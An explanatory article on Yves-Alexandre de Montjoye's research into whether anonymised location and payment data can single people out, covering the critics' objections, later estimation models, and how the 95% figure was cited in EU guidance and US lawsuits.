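# Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's Computational Privacy Group and the uniqueness argument against anonymisation

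## What did the "four points" studies measure?

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye leads a privacy research group at Imperial College London that tests whether data that companies and governments call anonymous really is. This work began with a 2013 study of mobile phone users' movements, in which de Montjoye and three co-authors reported that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the users. A second study, in 2015, put the figure for credit card customers at 90%. Newspapers and official documents repeated both numbers widely, and many readers took them for the share of people whom a stranger could name, which neither study measured.

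Organisations usually protect records about people by removing the names. A phone company sharing call records with researchers, for example, replaces each subscriber's name and number with a random code. Records that have codes in place of names and other direct identifiers are called pseudonymised data. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes pseudonymisation as common practice for location data. Institutions long treated it as enough. Some American privacy rules stop applying once a record contains nothing from a fixed list of identifiers, and *Meet New “De-Identification Deniers”* (2014), a post from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, noted that Princeton's ethics board exempted researchers who used such data from some of its requirements. European law is stricter. It treats pseudonymised data as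 personal data and exempts only anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person.

An attacker may already know something about a person, such as where she works or when she was in hospital, and can compare it with the data left in the records. This prior knowledge is called auxiliary information, and re-identification means using it to link a record without a name to the person it describes. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, recount the two best-known cases. Latanya Sweeney used the sex, birth date and ZIP code of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, from the voter register to find his record in a medical database without names. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew a little about a Netflix subscriber's taste in films had a better than 80% chance of picking out that subscriber among the 480,189 in a dataset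 the company had released.

### Counting the traces that fit

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues asked how much an attacker must know about someone's movements to pick out their records. They had fifteen months of a mobile operator's records on one and a half million people. Each entry gave an hour and an antenna, so a "place" here is the area around an antenna, which is much less precise than an address. A place and an hour together make a spatio-temporal point, and all the points under one person's code make up that person's trace.

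To measure unicity, researchers draw p points at random from one person's trace and search the whole dataset for traces that contain all p points. The person counts as unique if only their own trace matches. The dataset's unicity for p points is the share of people who are unique.

Four invented phone users, over a single day, are enough to show how it works:

| Code | 08:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
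| A17 | Station | Museum | Harbour |
| B42 | Station | Museum | Park |
| C08 | Station | Market | Harbour |
| D93 | Airport | Market | Park |

An attacker who knows only one point can rarely isolate a trace. The station at 08:00 fits three traces, and every other point fits two, except the airport, which fits only D93. Only one of the twelve possible single points isolates a trace, so unicity is 8%. With two points, unicity rises to 67%, because eight of the twelve possible pairs isolate a trace. For example, the museum at 13:00 fits A17 and B42, and the harbour at 19:00 fits A17 and C08, so only A17 fits both. With all three points, unicity is 100%. A17 can be isolated even though each of its points also appears in another trace, because the combination is rare.

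In the real phone data, two random points were enough to single out about half of the traces, and four were enough for 95%. The two-point figure matters more than its size suggests because, as Narayanan and Felten stress, two such points are likely to be a person's home and workplace. Friends know these locations, and data brokers sell them.

Coarsening the data, by using wider areas or longer time windows, reduces unicity only slowly. De Montjoye and colleagues coarsened the data in both ways and fitted a formula for unicity based on the data's resolution and the outside information available. They found that uniqueness "decays approximately as the 1/10 power of their resolution", so data that is r times coarser keeps about r<sup>−1/10</sup> of its unicity. For data ten times coarser, the factor is 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 0.79, which would reduce unicity from 95% to roughly 75%. Halving unicity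 would require data 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times coarser. These figures are rough, because they use only the one-tenth power, which de Montjoye and colleagues call approximate.

### From phones to credit cards

In January 2015 de Montjoye, Alex Pentland and two co-authors published a paper in *Science* that applied the same count to shopping. Their data covered three months of card payments by 1.1 million customers of one bank at 10,000 shops in an unnamed industrialised country. A point was now a shop and a day. Somebody who went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on the 24th might be the only customer who did both. Four points were enough to isolate 90% of customers.

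Knowing prices made people easier to single out. Even when the authors assumed that an attacker knew only a rough price band, such as $5 to $16 for a purchase of $15.13, unicity rose by 22% on average. Four points isolated 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of high earners and 88% of low earners. The odds of being isolated were about 1.2 times as high for women as for men, and about 1.7 times as high for high earners as for low earners. According to Fiore and colleagues, the authors guessed that this was because women and people with high incomes visited a greater variety of shops.

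The researchers then blurred these data too. When purchases were located only to within a 15-day window and a cluster of 350 shops, and prices were known only roughly, four points isolated fewer than 15% of customers, down from 90%. The paper's conclusion that coarse data "provide little anonymity" relies on an attacker knowing ten points instead of four, which raised the share back above 80%. Whether blurring helps therefore depends on how many purchases a realistic attacker can observe, which the uniqueness count doesn't measure.

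### Unique, matched, named

This procedure involves no names. Yet the 2015 card study called a customer "reidentified" when only one record matched the known points, and this looser wording spread. The phone study's project page, MIT Media Lab's *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*, says that four points are enough to "identify" 95 percent of individuals. Bohannon (2015), in a news story in the same issue of *Science* as the card study, wrote of de-anonymising people. Meyer and Gotz (2015), two health data researchers, took the study as a new demonstration that true anonymisation is virtually impossible in their letter *A new privacy debate*. *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, from the professional association IAPP, criticised the researchers for ignoring the difference between uniqueness and re-identification, and the media for repeating the result uncritically.

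Suppose a colleague saw Alice at the museum at 13:00 and at the harbour at 19:00. Only A17 in the table fits. But if the table covers one phone company's customers and Alice is with another company, A17 is a stranger who was in both places at those times. A record can therefore be the only one that fits without being the target's. The probability that a matched record really is the target's is the correctness of the match. To name the person behind a correctly matched record, the attacker also needs their own information to include a name.

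In April 2015, Barth-Jones, El Emam and three other specialists in health data, law and privacy argued the point further in a second letter to *Science*, *Assessing data intrusion threats*. They observed that nobody had linked a single card record to a person, and that the study had not shown that an attacker could reliably obtain the necessary points for any given customer. The study also had no evidence of population uniqueness, which would mean that nobody else in the whole population shared the pattern. The country presumably had many more than 1.1 million inhabitants, so a pattern that was unique among the bank's customers might well occur outside them. The data also lacked payments in cash and on other banks' cards, which they argued inflated the estimate further.

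In their reply, printed below the letter, de Montjoye and Pentland described an attacker, a retailer that receives card data without names from a bank for analysis and has a loyalty programme that records who bought what and when. They also listed receipts, public check-ins on Foursquare or Facebook, and the location logs of smartphone apps as sources an attacker could use. If some payments were made in cash, they argued, the attacker would only need a few more points. They wrote that assuming an attacker cannot know whether somebody is a customer of the bank lowers the estimated risk but not the actual risk.

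The critics are right about the word, because 90% is the share of customers with a distinctive set of four purchases inside one bank's files, and an attacker's success rate could be far lower. On sampling, the answer depends on what the attacker knows. A shop that has seen the customer's card knows that the customer is in the file, so a unique and accurate match is the right one, however large the country. Someone working from Facebook posts does not know this and may well match a stranger. The reply therefore shows that the threat is realistic for some attackers, but not that 90% measures it. Oddly, it also concludes that estimated probabilities of re-identification are no useful basis for policy, though the study had called ten weeks earlier for "a more quantitative assessment of the likelihood of reidentification".

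Narayanan and Felten, who are firmly on de Montjoye's side, had already distinguished uniqueness from re-identification more carefully in their defence of the phone study. De Montjoye and his colleagues named nobody in that study because they did not set out to. Uniqueness is a scientific fact about how people move, but the share of people an attacker can re-identify depends on what other information the attacker can get at the time, so it is not a fixed property of the dataset.

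The four-points studies took the attacker's points from the target dataset itself, so they matched perfectly. Two real sources never match this well, because they record different moments and locate people with different precision. Wang, Gao and colleagues later examined this gap between theory and practice in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, using phone records of more than two million subscribers and location data from social networks. Fiore and colleagues report that the attack methods of earlier papers were right well under 20% of the time, even with tens of points. A new method, designed to handle mismatches and gaps in the data, reached 40% at best.

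*Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) tried to pair phone users with public transport passengers in Singapore, across two datasets of roughly three million people each. The researchers had no list of true pairs to check against, but they estimated that they would match about 8% of users correctly from a week of data and 33% from a month. Both figures are far below 95%, although 8% would still be more than 200,000 people.

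The last step sometimes succeeds. Fiore and colleagues describe how a researcher named Tockar took the records of every yellow cab ride in New York in 2013 and searched gossip blogs for when and where celebrities had used cabs. The matches showed where the celebrities had come from or gone to, and how much they had tipped.

### Would better anonymisation have helped?

Another group of critics, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, objected to how the authors had prepared the data. Their *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018), which *Science* first printed as a comment in March 2016, calls unicity "a neologism for the plain old uniqueness notion". They point out that statisticians had worked on the problem for nearly four decades and had a standard remedy in k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying attributes with at least k − 1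 others, so an attacker who knows all those attributes has at most a one in k chance of guessing the right record.

Their technical complaint is that the card study blurred each attribute separately, in ranges fixed beforehand. The small table shows why that works badly. Merging the harbour and the park into "waterfront" makes A17 and B42 identical, but C08 and D93 each remain unique. A k-anonymity method looks at whole records. It would pair A17 with B42 and C08 with D93, then blur only what differs within each pair. The evening location would become "harbour or park" in every record, and the morning location would become "station or airport" in the second pair. Every record would then match another, and the museum and the market would be unchanged.

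To test this at scale, the three critics asked for the card data. De Montjoye and his co-authors declined, citing contractual and privacy reasons. They had offered a subsample and enough derived data to recheck their statistics, but this did not allow anyone to try a different protection on the full records. The critics instead used California's 3,985,166 hospital discharge records for 2009. *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2016) describes the experiment. They chose nine attributes that an outsider might know: hospital, age, sex, ethnicity, race, ZIP code, county, quarter of admission and length of stay. The state had already masked rare values, so the critics filled the gaps with synthetic values that followed the published distribution of the masked ones. In this partly synthetic dataset, almost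 75% of records were unique.

Their program sorted the records by similarity, cut the sorted list into groups of k, and replaced each value with the range of values in its group, which left no record unique. Blurring in fixed ranges did much worse, leaving 51 records unique even when every attribute was reduced to two broad intervals. Pairing the records (k = 2) also distorted the data less than the safest of the fixed blurrings in the main comparison. The critics admit that if everyone in a group has cancer, an attacker can still learn the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose. A further condition called t-closeness, which makes the sensitive values in each group resemble those in the whole dataset, removed that risk for their test case (high hospital bills) but made the data slightly less accurate.

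De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, answered that this dataset "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", on which such methods fail. Narayanan and Felten describe high-dimensional data as holding so many facts about each person that every record is likely to be unique and not even similar to any other. The lack of similar records undermines k-anonymity, because only similar records can be grouped without losing much detail. A hospital record with nine attributes will have others like it among four million. Fifteen months contain about 11,000 hours, and even the person with the most similar record to a given phone user's may be somewhere else for most of them, so making the two records alike would require blurring nearly everything.

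The hospital experiment also left out links between one person's records, since each record covered a single admission. Sánchez and colleagues attribute the high unicity of the card data to the code that linked each customer's purchases, and they call allowing such links "very rash" in a sensitive release. Removing the links does help. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reports that giving every user a new random code at regular intervals proved useful against the 2013 attack. But then nobody can follow a person over time, which is often why researchers wanted the data. For cases where the links must stay, Sánchez and colleagues point to a variant of k-anonymity that hides every combination of up to m transactions, though they did not try it on anything like the card data.

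The critics are right that uniqueness was an old idea, and that the failure of one crude way of blurring data could not show that every other way would fail. The reply is more convincing on location data, and some defenders of anonymisation had conceded that point before the dispute began. In a 2014 paper arguing that de-identification works, Ann Cavoukian, who later signed the Barth-Jones letter, and Daniel Castro wrote that it is "very difficult to de-identify mobility traces" and keep them good enough for most uses. ITIF also acknowledged the difficulty.

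More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan whose publishers had disguised the locations and dates. The researchers recovered the real ones from patterns of density and daily activity. They then tried several stronger protections, most of which add noise, whereas Sánchez and colleagues grouped similar records. Settings strong enough to protect people ruined the data for later use, while weaker ones that kept it useful left most of the leakage in place.

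## Do people stay unique in very large or partial datasets?

Some critics of the four-points studies accepted the counts but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. One objection, made in a 2015 letter to *Science*, was that the only matching record in a partial dataset may belong to a stranger. Another was that the studies each covered only about a million people, and uniqueness might vanish among twenty or sixty million, where everyone has more potential lookalikes. De Montjoye's group answered the first objection in 2019 and the second in 2021.

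### Could the match be somebody else?

The data scientist Luk Arbuckle also raised the first objection in *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015), an article for INFORMS, an American association of operations researchers. He noted that statisticians have methods for estimating whether people who are unique in a sample are also unique in the population, and that the card study had used none of them.

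Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to estimate how likely a re-identification is to be correct for each individual. They imagine a health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, without names but with birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, John Doe. The insurer can reply that the record might belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out or, if the employer doesn't know who insures Doe, to anyone in California. This argument is weaker if Doe's combination of attributes is rare in the whole population.

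Counting records in a sample can't show how rare a combination of attributes is in the population, because one that occurs once among 1,000 people might be one in a thousand or one in ten million. The researchers' model therefore estimates two simpler things from the sample: how common each value of each attribute is, and how strongly each pair of attributes is related. It combines these using a Gaussian copula, which gives every person a hidden score for each attribute. The scores follow bell curves and are correlated, so someone with a high score for age might also tend to have a high score for number of children. A person's rank on each score determines their value for that attribute, so that each value occurs as often as the model estimated. The probability p of a whole record is the chance of drawing scores that produce those values. Fifteen attributes require only 105 correlations,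 one for each pair.

Suppose that one of the n people in a population has a certain record. Each of the others has probability p of having the same one, so the chance that nobody else does is

ξ = (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>

A match can be right even if the person isn't unique. If two other people share the record, a guess is right one time in three. Averaging over all the possible numbers of lookalikes gives the correctness of the match:

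κ = (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>) / (np)

The authors applied this to William Weld, the governor whose medical record Latanya Sweeney found from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. A model trained on a 5% census sample gave ξ = 0.58. For a large population ξ is almost exactly e<sup>−np</sup>, so np, the expected number of other people in Massachusetts who shared Weld's three attributes, is about 0.545. The correctness is then (1 − 0.58)/0.545, or 0.77. Adding up the cases gives the same answer. There is a 58% chance that nobody else shared the attributes and the match was certain, a 32% chance that one other person did and the match had a 1/2 chance of being right, and a 9% chance that two others did and it had a 1/3 chance. On these three attributes alone, the most famous re-identification in the field had a 23% chance of being wrong. If the record had also shown that Weld had five children, the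 correctness would have been 99.8%.

The researchers tested the model on populations in which they could count the true share of unique people. They made 210 test populations, of between about 7,000 and 9 million people, by choosing different sets of attributes from American census records, a leaked Turkish population register and three collections of survey data. The model's estimates were off by 1.8 percentage points on average when it was trained on the whole population, and by 4.1 points when it was trained on 1%.

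Predictions about individuals matter more to an attacker. Given one unique and one non-unique record, the model ranked the unique one higher between 84% and 97% of the time. On average, 6.7% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. A perfectly calibrated model would have been wrong less than 5% of the time, so this one was slightly overconfident. It also assumes a random sample, and the patients of one hospital are not a random sample. For such cases, the authors suggest training the model on census data and then applying it to the hospital's file.

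So the insurer's excuse is good for only some customers, and an employer with this model could work out whether Doe is one of them.

The best-known number in the paper also comes from the Massachusetts calculation, in which the researchers estimated that 99.98% of people in the state would be unique on fifteen demographic attributes. In the abstract, they wrote that "99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset" with fifteen such attributes. Extending the result from the state to the country may matter little, at least if the attributes include a ZIP code, which nobody outside the state can share. The change from "unique" to "re-identified" matters more, because the claim then holds only for an attacker who knows all fifteen of the target's attributes and finds them recorded identically in the dataset. The researchers did not re-identify anybody to get this figure.

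In *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (Science Media Centre, 2019), a collection of comments for journalists, Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology, pointed out that almost all of the paper's examples include an exact date of birth and a postcode. British medical research databases give researchers neither, so he thought the implications for such research were "not strong", though much greater for public social media data. This is a fair limit on the headline numbers, but the keepers of those databases could still apply the paper's method to the attributes they do release.

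A summary on the group's website at Imperial College London goes further than the paper, stating that sampling "does not decrease the risk of re-identification". Whether it does depends on where the attacker starts. In a later paper, *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022), Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues distinguish an attacker who picks a record and looks for its owner from one who picks a person and looks for their record. They prepared a Covid survey of 18,903 people in Ontario for release, out of a population of 13.4 million. After they blurred the data, the first attacker would succeed 7.2% of the time and the second 0.09%. The second could never have succeeded more than 0.14% of the time, because only that share of Ontarians had answered the survey. Sampling protects the people it leaves out, but it does much less for those whose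 records are in the file.

Khaled El Emam, a co-author of that paper, had signed the 2015 letter to *Science* against the card study. His team's method is close to Rocher's, though their paper does not cite the 2019 one. Both methods fit a Gaussian copula by matching how much the attributes in each pair reveal about each other. El Emam's team then averaged the result with that of a second, more flexible copula, and the median error stayed below five points in tests on four datasets. Rocher and colleagues wanted the odds for one person, while El Emam's team wanted an average for the dataset, so that its owner could blur the data until the average fell below a threshold, commonly 9%, before sharing it.

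### Does uniqueness disappear as datasets grow?

El Emam had earlier quantified the second objection. In his IAPP article, he guessed that the 1.1 million card customers came from a country with about 22 million potential cardholders, which made them a 5% sample. He simulated a population of that size and found that 90% of the sample could look unique even if fewer than 1% of the population were unique. He called this much more likely than 90% of the population being unique.

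His simulation contained only unique people and "doubles", who share their purchases with exactly one other person. In a 5% sample, a double's partner is missing 95% of the time, which makes the double look unique. If the whole population were doubles, 95% of the people in the sample would look unique, more than the card study found. So 90% of a sample can look unique even if nobody in the population is. The same result is equally possible if 90% of the population is unique and the rest have so many lookalikes that some always appear in the sample.

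Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye proved in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) that El Emam's method always gives the lowest possible estimate of how many people are truly unique. People who aren't unique look unique in a sample only when all their lookalikes are missing from it, which happens most often to people with just one lookalike. These doubles therefore account for as much of the sample's uniqueness as non-unique people can, leaving the smallest share to truly unique people.

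The researchers also tested the method on data where they knew the answer. In a sample of 200,000 phone users from a population of one million, two points singled out 86%. From this, the method estimates that 30% of the full million are unique. It assumes that the other 70% each have one double, who is missing from a one-in-five sample 80% of the time, which gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86. The true figure for the million was about 70%.

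Jiang and colleagues point out that people can be at risk even when no one in the data is unique. If everyone has exactly one double, an attacker can still match a record to the right person half the time.

Farzanehfar and colleagues found that four points singled out 98% of a million phone users in three months of records. With three points, the share fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. To estimate the share in larger populations, they built a simple simulation. It gives each simulated user ten neighbouring antennas and a number of records, and sets the time and place of each record according to the daily rhythm of phone use and how people divide their time between favourite places. By this simulation, four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people.

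The 93% figure for 60 million people is rough. For 20 million people, the simulation gives a unicity of about 99%, slightly more than the 98% measured for one million, even though unicity can only fall as people join a dataset. A drop from 99% to 93% between 20 and 60 million is hard to reconcile with the paper's proof that the decline slows as the dataset grows.

The proof gives a more cautious figure. If the decline can only slow down, a straight line extended from its current rate must fall below the true value. Near one million users, four-point unicity was falling by about 1.3 percentage points per additional million. Extending that rate over another 59 million people gives a lower bound of 22%. With five known points, the lower bound is 87%. The proof requires that everyone's movements come from one common pattern and that individuals move independently. Families don't, but the authors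 consider such links negligible at this scale. The bound is also sensitive to the measured rate of decline, because any error in that rate is multiplied by 59. If the true rate were 1.6 percentage points per million, the four-point bound would be close to zero.

The researchers also varied the simulation's inputs to see how much the result depended on them. Across 63 versions with different levels of phone activity and different habits of movement, four points singled out an average of 88% of 20 million people. The lowest share was 43%, which is less than half the headline figure but still far above 1%.

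El Emam seems not to have answered the 2021 paper in print. The estimator he published with Jiang a year later no longer assumes doubles, because it simulates a whole population in which groups of lookalikes can be any size. He could still object that he had written about card payments, while the 2021 paper measured phone locations. The paper says other detailed data should behave the same way, but it did not test any.

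Data on app use suggest that whether people stay unique in a large dataset depends a good deal on the type of data. Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, studied 3.5 million people in 33 countries. An attacker who knew four random apps that each person had used could single out only 21.8% of people, while one who knew each person's four least popular apps could single out 91.2%. They describe both attackers as unrealistic and treat the second result as an upper limit. Knowing that somebody uses a popular messaging app hardly narrows the search in a large crowd, whereas knowing which antenna their phone connected to at a given hour usually does.

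### A law for how identification scales

The copula model needs a sample of the data and works only for tables with a modest number of attributes. *Anonymization in the 21st Century* (Rocher, 2019), a doctoral thesis that Hendrickx and de Montjoye supervised, included an early version of a more general model for cases where nobody can access the data. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) developed it into a way to forecast correctness from small experiments. The user needs to know only how often a technique identified the right person in groups of a few different sizes.

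The theory starts from groups of people who look the same to the attacker. In a group of four, each person has a one in four chance of being picked correctly, so the sizes of the groups determine the average correctness. A Pitman–Yor process describes those sizes. It works like repeatedly breaking a stick at random, where each piece is the share of the population in one group. Two parameters control the breaking. Entropy, h, measures how much the attacker's information narrows the search on average, and tail complexity, γ, measures how unevenly people are spread, from a few common types to a long tail of very rare ones.

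In the paper's example, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000. The scaling law predicts 21% for 10,000 people, whereas another drop of 19 percentage points would give 61%. Accuracy would fall in roughly the same way if people belonged to about 2,150 equally common types. Fewer than 5% of people would share their type with somebody else in a group of 100, and about 37% would in a group of 1,000. In a group of 10,000, each type would have between four and five people on average, so a guess would be right about one time in five.

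Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves of correctness against population size. Exact matching on fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, produced 400 of the curves, including 150 from artificial data. Another 18 came from matching on a few known details, such as apps or purchases, and 58 came from published machine learning experiments with faces, writing, movements and phone contacts. In forecasts for a population ten times larger than the one measured, the typical error was 5.1 points for exact matching, 3.6 for matching on known details and 10.2 for machine learning. The paper's introduction presents the 5.1 figure as if it covered all the curves. For a population a thousand times larger, the errors were between 23 and 33 points.

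Forecasts for the whole world therefore deserve caution, but they show why techniques that are equally accurate in a small group can differ in accuracy in a larger one. Among 100 people, the face recognition system in the study (Google's FaceNet) and a deep learning method for recognising authors by their writing style are about equally accurate. The law predicts that FaceNet would pick the right face out of 7.53 billion 62% of the time, while the accuracy of author recognition drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

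The two methods differ mainly in the tail, with a γ of 1.0 for FaceNet and 0.33 for the writing method. When γ is low, most people are about equally distinctive, so once a crowd is large enough to contain a lookalike for one person, it soon contains lookalikes for nearly everyone. When γ is high, people with common features are confused with others sooner, but people with rare features remain identifiable in very large crowds, so average correctness falls slowly. A heavy tail can also hurt the attacker, since with 40 bits of entropy, correctness for the world's population would be 99% at γ = 0 but only 45% at γ = 1.

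The measurements behind these two forecasts covered at most a million faces and 500 authors. They also describe particular methods, so a better method of recognising writing would have a different curve.

In the published *Peer Review File*, Vanessa Teague, who had co-written a study of re-identification in Australian health records, raised a sharper objection. She doubted that two parameters could capture the variety of human lives, and asked why anyone should care about the average. If Alice is easy to identify in a dataset, adding thousands of people who look nothing like her lowers the average correctness but makes her no harder to identify. The authors replied to the first point by comparing their model to the normal distribution, which leaves out genetics and diet but still describes people's heights well. On the second, they agreed that a low average cannot show that a release is safe,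 but said that their method works only with averages because its input is the number of successful identifications out of the number tried.

They did add an analysis that supports Teague's worry. For data with a heavy tail, the number of unique people keeps rising as the population grows, even while their share of it falls. The final paper warns that a low average correctness does not make a release anonymous, because an average of 5% still leaves some people identifiable and applies to only one technique and one set of auxiliary information. A high average would probably be enough to show a risk, if the assumptions about the attacker are reasonable.

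## How did the figures enter regulators' guidance and court papers?

The phone study appeared in March 2013. Just over a year later, the European Union's data protection authorities quoted its 95% figure in their joint guidance on anonymous data, and from 2020 American lawyers and officials used it too. They mostly copied the number correctly, but they attached different verbs to it and used it to prove different points, depending on the law they were working with.

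### The European tests of anonymity

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of national data protection authorities, used the phone study in its guidance, *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, to show that replacing names with codes does not make location data anonymous. The opinion reported that four points were enough to single out 95% of "the population", and two for more than half.

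"Single out" is accurate because the study counted traces that matched nobody else's, but "population" is a looser description of one phone company's customers. The authorities added, in brackets, that one of the two points is very likely to be "home" or "office". That is a reasonable guess about where people use their phones, but the study chose points at random and did not classify them as homes or offices. The authorities also credited the paper to *Nature* instead of *Scientific Reports*, a less selective journal from the same publisher.

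The study suited European law unusually well. That law covers information about any person who is identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26, in its preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The Article 29 Working Party turned this into three tests. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person with significant probability. Inference can work without singling anyone out. In the Working Party's example, every patient in a table who was born in 1964 had a heart attack, so anyone who knows that a patient was born that year can learn the diagnosis.

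The European authorities wrote that identification includes singling a person out, as well as finding their name or address. Unicity measures singling out almost directly. The strongest complaint against the card study, that nobody had matched a name to any record, is therefore weaker in Europe than elsewhere.

Still, high unicity doesn't settle the legal question. Recital 26 concerns the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, whereas a unicity count assumes that the attacker has the four points. Data that fail one of the three tests may still count as anonymous under the opinion, which calls for "a thorough evaluation of the identification risks" in such cases. In the authorities' summary table, replacing names with codes fails all three tests, but k-anonymity prevents singling out. The authorities also thought that well-designed combinations of techniques could protect people.

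Khaled El Emam, one of the card study's critics, also criticised the opinion. In *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, El Emam and Álvarez (2015) granted that it had clarified some topics but found that it "did not advance understanding" of other critical ones. They wanted to check its recommendations against what disclosure-control specialists already did and could put into practice.

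The law then moved closer to the opinion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has its own Recital 26, which lists singling out as an example of the means to consider. The 1995 directive had not mentioned singling out.

### Location data in the pandemic

In April 2020 governments wanted phone companies' location data to model the spread of Covid-19. European rules on electronic communications allowed the companies to share this data only if they had anonymised it or, for some kinds of data, if users had consented. Governments' access therefore depended largely on whether anyone could anonymise the data.

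The European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, addressed this in its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020). The Board wrote that people's mobility traces are "inherently highly correlated and unique", and can therefore be vulnerable to re-identification "under certain circumstances". A footnote cites the phone study and a 2017 paper about attacks on aggregate location data. The Board gave no percentage, and its wording is more careful than in the other documents that cite the study, because it treats uniqueness as a reason re-identification might succeed, not as a count of successes. It added that nobody can fully anonymise a single person's trace over a long period, perhaps even if the trace keeps only the places where the person spends a lot of time.

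The Board also wrote that many options for effective anonymisation exist, provided a company treats the dataset as a whole instead of disguising one trace at a time. The footnote to that sentence also cites de Montjoye, for a 2018 paper on privacy-conscientious uses of mobile phone data, so the Board drew on his work for both the problem and ways of dealing with it.

Hope and Johns wrote in *Imperial privacy expert's warnings about location data influence EU guidelines*, a news item from Imperial College London, that de Montjoye's research had "helped to inform" the guidelines. Their evidence is these two citations. They also mistakenly presented the research as a finding about location data used in contact tracing tools. The 2013 records came from a phone company, and the Board cited the study in its passage on anonymising location data. It advised that contact tracing apps don't need to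 track anyone's location.

De Montjoye has also advised policymakers directly. According to the biography on his group's website (AI Security and Privacy Lab, *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye*), he was a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, in 2018 and 2019. He also advised Didier Reynders, justice commissioner until 2024, on AI and data protection, and the Belgian parliament appointed him as an expert to the country's data protection authority, which has a seat on the Board.

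Such posts are a possible route into official texts. The biography links only one text to a post, the report *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, which de Montjoye co-wrote as Vestager's adviser. For the guidance on anonymity, the evidence of influence is the footnotes, which don't show who suggested them. The timing also makes it less likely that the posts had much influence. The Working Party quoted the 95% figure in 2014, when he was still a doctoral student at MIT and four years before he took the post with Vestager.

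### Two American lawsuits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so American courts have to decide whether people could reasonably expect privacy in the records that a government collects. In 2020 plaintiffs in Baltimore and Los Angeles cited the phone study in federal court.

Baltimore's police had hired a company whose planes could photograph around 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel. Community activists represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, sued in April 2020, and the court record published by the ACLU lists the study as Exhibit D. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law (2020) also cited it in a brief supporting the activists' request for a rehearing.

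The plaintiffs won in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), where the full Fourth Circuit held that looking at the data was a search because the programme let police "deduce from the whole of individuals' movements". An exhibit shows what lawyers wanted the judges to read, which may not be what persuaded them. The police also had better ways of identifying people than four random points. Their contract provided for combining the aerial tracks with street cameras and licence plate readers, so whoever held the tracks also had the auxiliary information. A report on a suspect could include pictures from the cameras that the suspect had passed.

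Los Angeles required companies that rent out electric scooters to send the city the start, end and route of every trip, without the rider's name. The ACLU Foundation of Southern California challenged this rule in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2020), and wrote in its complaint that researchers "could identify 50% of people from only two randomly chosen data points". This overstates the study's finding. "Unique in the Crowd" singled out traces but did not try to find out whose they were. The lawyers' error is partly excusable because the study itself, in a sentence quoted in their footnote, describes four points as enough to "uniquely identify 95% of the individuals".

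The statistic also fits scooter data badly. In the phone data, one code linked all of a person's records. The city's data had a code for the scooter but none for the rider, so nothing tied a rider's trips together. Somebody who identified one trip would learn where it had started and finished, and perhaps why the rider had made it, but not where else the rider had gone. On the other hand, the scooters often reported their position to within a few feet, while the phone records showed only the area around an antenna. The complaint's example of a trip from an office building to the front of a house shows the privacy risk better than the statistic does, because anyone who knows where the rider lives and works can tell whose trip it was.

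To argue that a distinctive trip could be linked to a known person, the lawyers quoted a news article about the Singapore study that tried to match phone users with public transport passengers. This was closer to what they needed to show, but they did not give the study's estimated success rate, which was well below 50% even with a month of data.

The city asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2020, according to the timeline in the ACLU of Southern California's *Sanchez v Los Angeles Department of Transportation*, and Judge Dolly Gee did so the following February. In her order, included in PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *Justin Sanchez et al v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation et al*, she recognised the plaintiffs' concern about the "unprecedented breadth and scope" of the collection but suggested that it might be a matter for public policy. Her legal reason was that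 riders had no reasonable expectation of privacy in anonymous data, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Justin Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022).

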